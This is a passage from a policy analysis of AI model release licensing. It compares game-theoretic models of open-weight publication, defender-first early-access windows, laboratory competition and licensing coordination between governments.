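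Commey treats the waits of adversaries and defenders as independent, which fits theft better than foreign competition. When a Chinese laboratory publishes weights, both groups can download them on the same day. Any remaining difference in their waits depends on who can run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which a state agency can afford more easily than a small hospital can.

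### The threshold for open release

Restriction prevents only the harm that sophisticated adversaries would have done before they found a substitute. If they do harm at a steady rate, the prevented harm is a share ρ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted harm they could do with immediate access, where λ is now their substitution rate. The share is 27% at the baseline rate of 0.95 and 8% at a rate of 4, where the average wait for a substitute is three months.

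Open release also helps defenders and ordinary users, but it enables opportunistic misuse and nobody can reverse it. Let N be the net value of these other effects, measured as a share of the harm that sophisticated adversaries could do with immediate access. Open release is better than control when N is larger than the share of harm that restriction prevents. Rearranged, the condition is

λ > ρ(1 − N)/N

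If N is 0.4, the threshold is 0.525, so open release is better when adversaries would find a substitute in less than 1.9 years on average. If N is 0.1, open release is better only when they would find one in less than four months on average. If N is zero or negative, control is better however quickly they would find one. Open release is always better if N is 1 or more.

When an adversary already has a substitute, restricting a model prevents none of that adversary's harm, and the decision depends entirely on N. But the substitute has to be adequate for the task the adversary has in mind. An open model that finds software flaws well may still be unable to carry out a whole attack, so withholding a model that can do both would slow the adversary down.

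A laboratory might not choose the policy that is best for society. Controlled access earns subscription revenue even if it delays no attacker, so Commey expects some laboratories to restrict too much. Others may publish too readily, because a free model can hurt a competitor while its misuse harms people outside the laboratory.

### What the 2,048 cases measure

In the full welfare model, harm can rise disproportionately as attackers' advantage over defenders grows. Commey calculated welfare for the baseline and for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including substitution rates, misuse and the permanent welfare loss from publication.

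| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of cases in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline case, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

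The shares depend on the range Commey chose for each input. Commey spread the cases evenly across each range, without evidence that every value in it was equally likely. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, even though the facts about AI were the same in both calculations. The shares are therefore not probabilities, and a regulator can't conclude from them that publishing a given model has a 43.6% chance of being the right decision.

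Controlled access won 2.5% of the cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% in the quarter with the slowest adversary substitution to 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. Misuse by people with few other options may therefore be a stronger reason for control than misuse by foreign states.

The results also depend on how much open release is assumed to benefit ordinary users. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights bring more than four times the general benefit of controlled access. Commey varied the size of this advantage but never reversed it. Controlled access won 31.5% of cases when the advantage was in the smallest quarter of its range and 6.5% when it was in the largest quarter.

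### How much a head start is worth

A defender-first window protects a system only if its defenders finish their work before the window closes and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the adversary in a race with no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes. Commey's baseline deployment rate is 2.5 a year, so deployment takes about five months on average.

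| Adversary substitution rate | 30-day window | 90-day window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitute) | 19% | 46% | 92% |
| 0.95 a year | 18% | 42% | 70% |
| 4 a year | 16% | 31% | 38% |

Foreign substitutes matter far more to long windows than to short ones. In a 30-day window, most defenders fail because they haven't finished installing fixes. Removing every substitute would raise the chance of success from 18% to 19%, while doubling the speed of deployment would raise it to 33%. A government that can get only a short delay should therefore focus on helping defenders install fixes. At a substitution rate of 4, by contrast, even an unlimited window would give only a 38% chance of success.

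Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 would have a 9% chance of success at the baseline rates. That estimate may be too high, because in the formula some defenders finish on the first day. If every fix needed two weeks of testing before defenders could start deploying it, a 30-day window would succeed only about 10% of the time.

The time gives defenders a head start only if they have the model. The US order allows 30 days for government access, but this protects hospitals or banks only if officials use the model to find flaws and share what they learn.

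### A game about release timing

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also studies early access for defenders, but lets the attacker and defender respond to each other. A laboratory moves first by releasing its new model to everyone, giving it to defenders a chosen number of weeks before the public, or withholding it from both sides. The defender and the attacker then compete over a few software flaws.

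The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it, or work out the flaw from a released patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model raises its chance of success.

The estimated success rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview show why the order of access matters. For a single flaw, ignoring attacks based on shipped patches, they imply these average times:

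| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the new model to both sides speeds up the patch by three weeks and the attack by more than four, so the defender falls further behind. Giving it only to the defender puts the patch ahead of the attack. In the full game with two flaws, the laboratory's best choice for Mythos Preview was a 24-week window, which reduced the share of weeks with an attack to 27%, from 34% under public release.

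Some practical evidence supports the idea. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

Landolt and colleagues also varied their estimates at random, and early access for defenders was best in 80–95% of the trials. The length of the window is much less certain, since it halved to 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two. Five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results. The cost of delay to the laboratory was also an assumption.

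The game's most important omission for release licensing is competition between laboratories. In the game, the attacker can't get a comparable model from anyone else during the window. At Commey's baseline substitution rate, adversaries would have a 35% chance of finding one within 168 days, and at a rate of 4 the chance would be 84%. Adding rivals would probably shorten the best window, because the head start would be less secure and the laboratory would lose customers while it waited.

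### Why laboratories that are behind publish

The models so far take the laboratory's position in the race as given. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, instead ask when publishing helps a laboratory to catch up. In their game, each laboratory chooses whether to open its model. Opening it brings improvements from outside developers and helps with recruitment, but rivals can learn from the open model. Each laboratory wants to maximise its lead over its best rival or, if it is behind, minimise the gap.

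A laboratory should therefore publish if its own gain is larger than the resulting improvement in its best rival's position. Suppose three laboratories start with scores of 100, 95 and 70, and publishing would add 5 points to the publisher's score.

| Laboratory | Gain to its best rival if it publishes | Change in its relative position | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (100) | 8 | −3 | Stay closed |
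| Second (95) | 6 | −1 | Stay closed |
| Third (70) | 2 | +3 | Publish |

This outcome is stable because the leaders learn little from the third laboratory's weaker model, while the third gains a good deal from outside help. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) similarly finds, using an economic model, that a larger quality lead over open alternatives favours keeping a model closed. Meta's record fits both results, since the company published Llama when it was behind and kept Muse Wonder closed when it had nearly caught up.

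A licensing rule can change the third laboratory's choice. If review reduced its gain from publishing by 4 points, the laboratory would gain 1 point and its best rival 2, so it would keep the model closed. A foreign laboratory in the same position would still publish if it needed no licence, so open publication would shift abroad even though no developer had relocated.

Mladenovic and colleagues also allow partial openness, such as publishing weights without training data. They prove that a stable combination of choices always exists if each laboratory can choose any degree of openness. When the choice is all or nothing, determining whether there is a stable outcome in which at least one laboratory publishes can be extremely hard with many laboratories, though a computer can solve small cases.

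The game includes scientific progress but leaves out profit and harm. Because Nvidia sells chips, it may publish a model even if publication helps a competing laboratory. A leading laboratory may publish a dangerous model if doing so improves its position. The result is therefore a prediction about competition, and a regulator can't use it to determine which models are safe to publish.

### Moving risk to less visible places

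Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in the paper *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to models can make AI use harder to supervise. People who lose access may turn to unauthorised tools or to suppliers outside Western regulation. Countries without advanced chips may also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, because they could have adapted an open model but can't train their own.

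Closing a monitored AI service increases misuse if the share of misusers who move to an unmonitored model is larger than the share the provider was failing to stop. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model and the provider stops half of them. If a government closes the service and 600 of the 1,000 move to a model that nobody monitors, the number of successful misusers rises from 500 to 600. If only 400 move, it falls to 400.

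This applies less well to open weights, although Gomes is mainly defending them. Nobody monitors a model on a private computer, so a user who replaces one downloaded model with another is no harder to see than before. Restriction reduces visibility more when people who used open models through a domestic cloud company that kept records switch to a foreign one.

Gomes's evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not how many do so because of release licensing. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Employers had banned these tools, and the 69% includes leaders who only suspected that employees were using them. US authorities also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that some chips got past export controls but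 not how many the controls stopped.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) offers a related explanation for the growth of Chinese open models. When access to closed systems becomes uncertain, a model that people can run and modify themselves becomes more valuable.

Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce risks, especially for extreme capabilities, but wants governments to offer supervised alternatives alongside them, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. In the long term, Gomes prefers building checks into AI chips, so that outsiders could verify how people use the chips without seeing the model or the data. Older chips would stay outside the system for years, and a government could misuse the checks to shut down legitimate work.

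### Two governments deciding whether to license

Displacement abroad depends on what other governments do. The table below illustrates this with invented payoffs. Each government decides whether to license releases, and the first number in each cell is government A's payoff. The letter x stands for the payoff to a government that doesn't license releases while the other does.

| | B licenses | B does not license |
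|---|---|---|
| A licenses | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| A does not license | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both governments prefer mutual licensing to no licensing. A government that licenses alone gets nothing, because its laboratories lose business and dangerous models are still available from the other country.

If x is 4, mutual licensing isn't stable, because each government could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by dropping licensing. The other would then drop it too, to get 1 instead of 0, and neither would gain by restoring it alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar pattern in real policy, in which governments say they support responsible AI but delay concrete rules because they believe they are in a race.

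If x is 2, mutual licensing is stable too, because a government that dropped its licence would fall from 3 to 2. Mutual non-licensing is still stable, so the governments could remain there even though both would prefer mutual licensing. Each would benefit from licensing only if it believed the other was more than 50% likely to do the same. A treaty or a visible first step could therefore help, even if nobody could enforce the treaty.

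### What could change the payoff

Shared danger could lower x. Suppose a government that is alone in not licensing gets 4 if all goes well but −16 if a model causes a disaster at home. With the other payoffs unchanged, a 5% chance of disaster lowers its expected payoff to 3, and a 10% chance lowers it to 2. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this argument about building superintelligence. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%.

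Governments can also lower x. A country with a large market could require foreign models to pass its tests before companies sell access to them, so foreign laboratories would gain less from lax rules at home. It could restrict chips, as the United States did in November. Faster reviews would lower x too, because licensed laboratories would lose less business. But x would rise if customers permanently abandoned licensed suppliers after a short interruption.

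The governments will also face this choice again with each new generation of models. Suppose x is 4 and a government that drops its licence faces mutual non-licensing in every later round. It gains 1 now and loses 2 each time after that. Mutual licensing can then hold if the government values each round at more than a third as much as the one before it. If it could hide the change for one extra round, the threshold would rise to about 58%.

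Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar problem with secrecy in a much more detailed game. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance their AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the better model gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. At low risk, racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing", in which the leader pauses for safety to catch up, are stable. At high risk, only pacing is stable.

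Their equations also show how dangerous racing must be before two firms level with safety would both prefer pacing. Suppose profits grow at a rate of 0.4 a year when both race, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The danger must then equal a constant disaster rate of at least 0.2 a year, or about an 18% chance of disaster in the first year. Below that, even two firms that trusted each other completely would earn more by racing. A government that counted deaths and other public losses would want restraint at a lower level of risk.

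Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because one firm can build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, confidential reviews like the American ones let domestic officials see what a laboratory has built but give a foreign government no reason to slow its own laboratories.

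Competition within each country matters too. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), when a market is above a critical size, firms race to build AI as capable as people even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Regulating firms' resources, or giving them ways to commit to restraint, can improve the outcome under some conditions. A government may therefore have reason to restrain its own laboratories even without an agreement with other countries.

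The two-government table leaves out most of this detail. It assumes identical payoffs for both governments, but those of the United States and China may differ. If x were 4 for one and 2 for the other, mutual licensing would fail because one government would still gain by abandoning it. The table also omits the European Union and treats licensing as a yes-or-no choice. In practice, the American review has covered closed models, while China's draft would grant licences for open releases automatically. Both governments could therefore say they license releases without restricting the spread of the most capable open weights.
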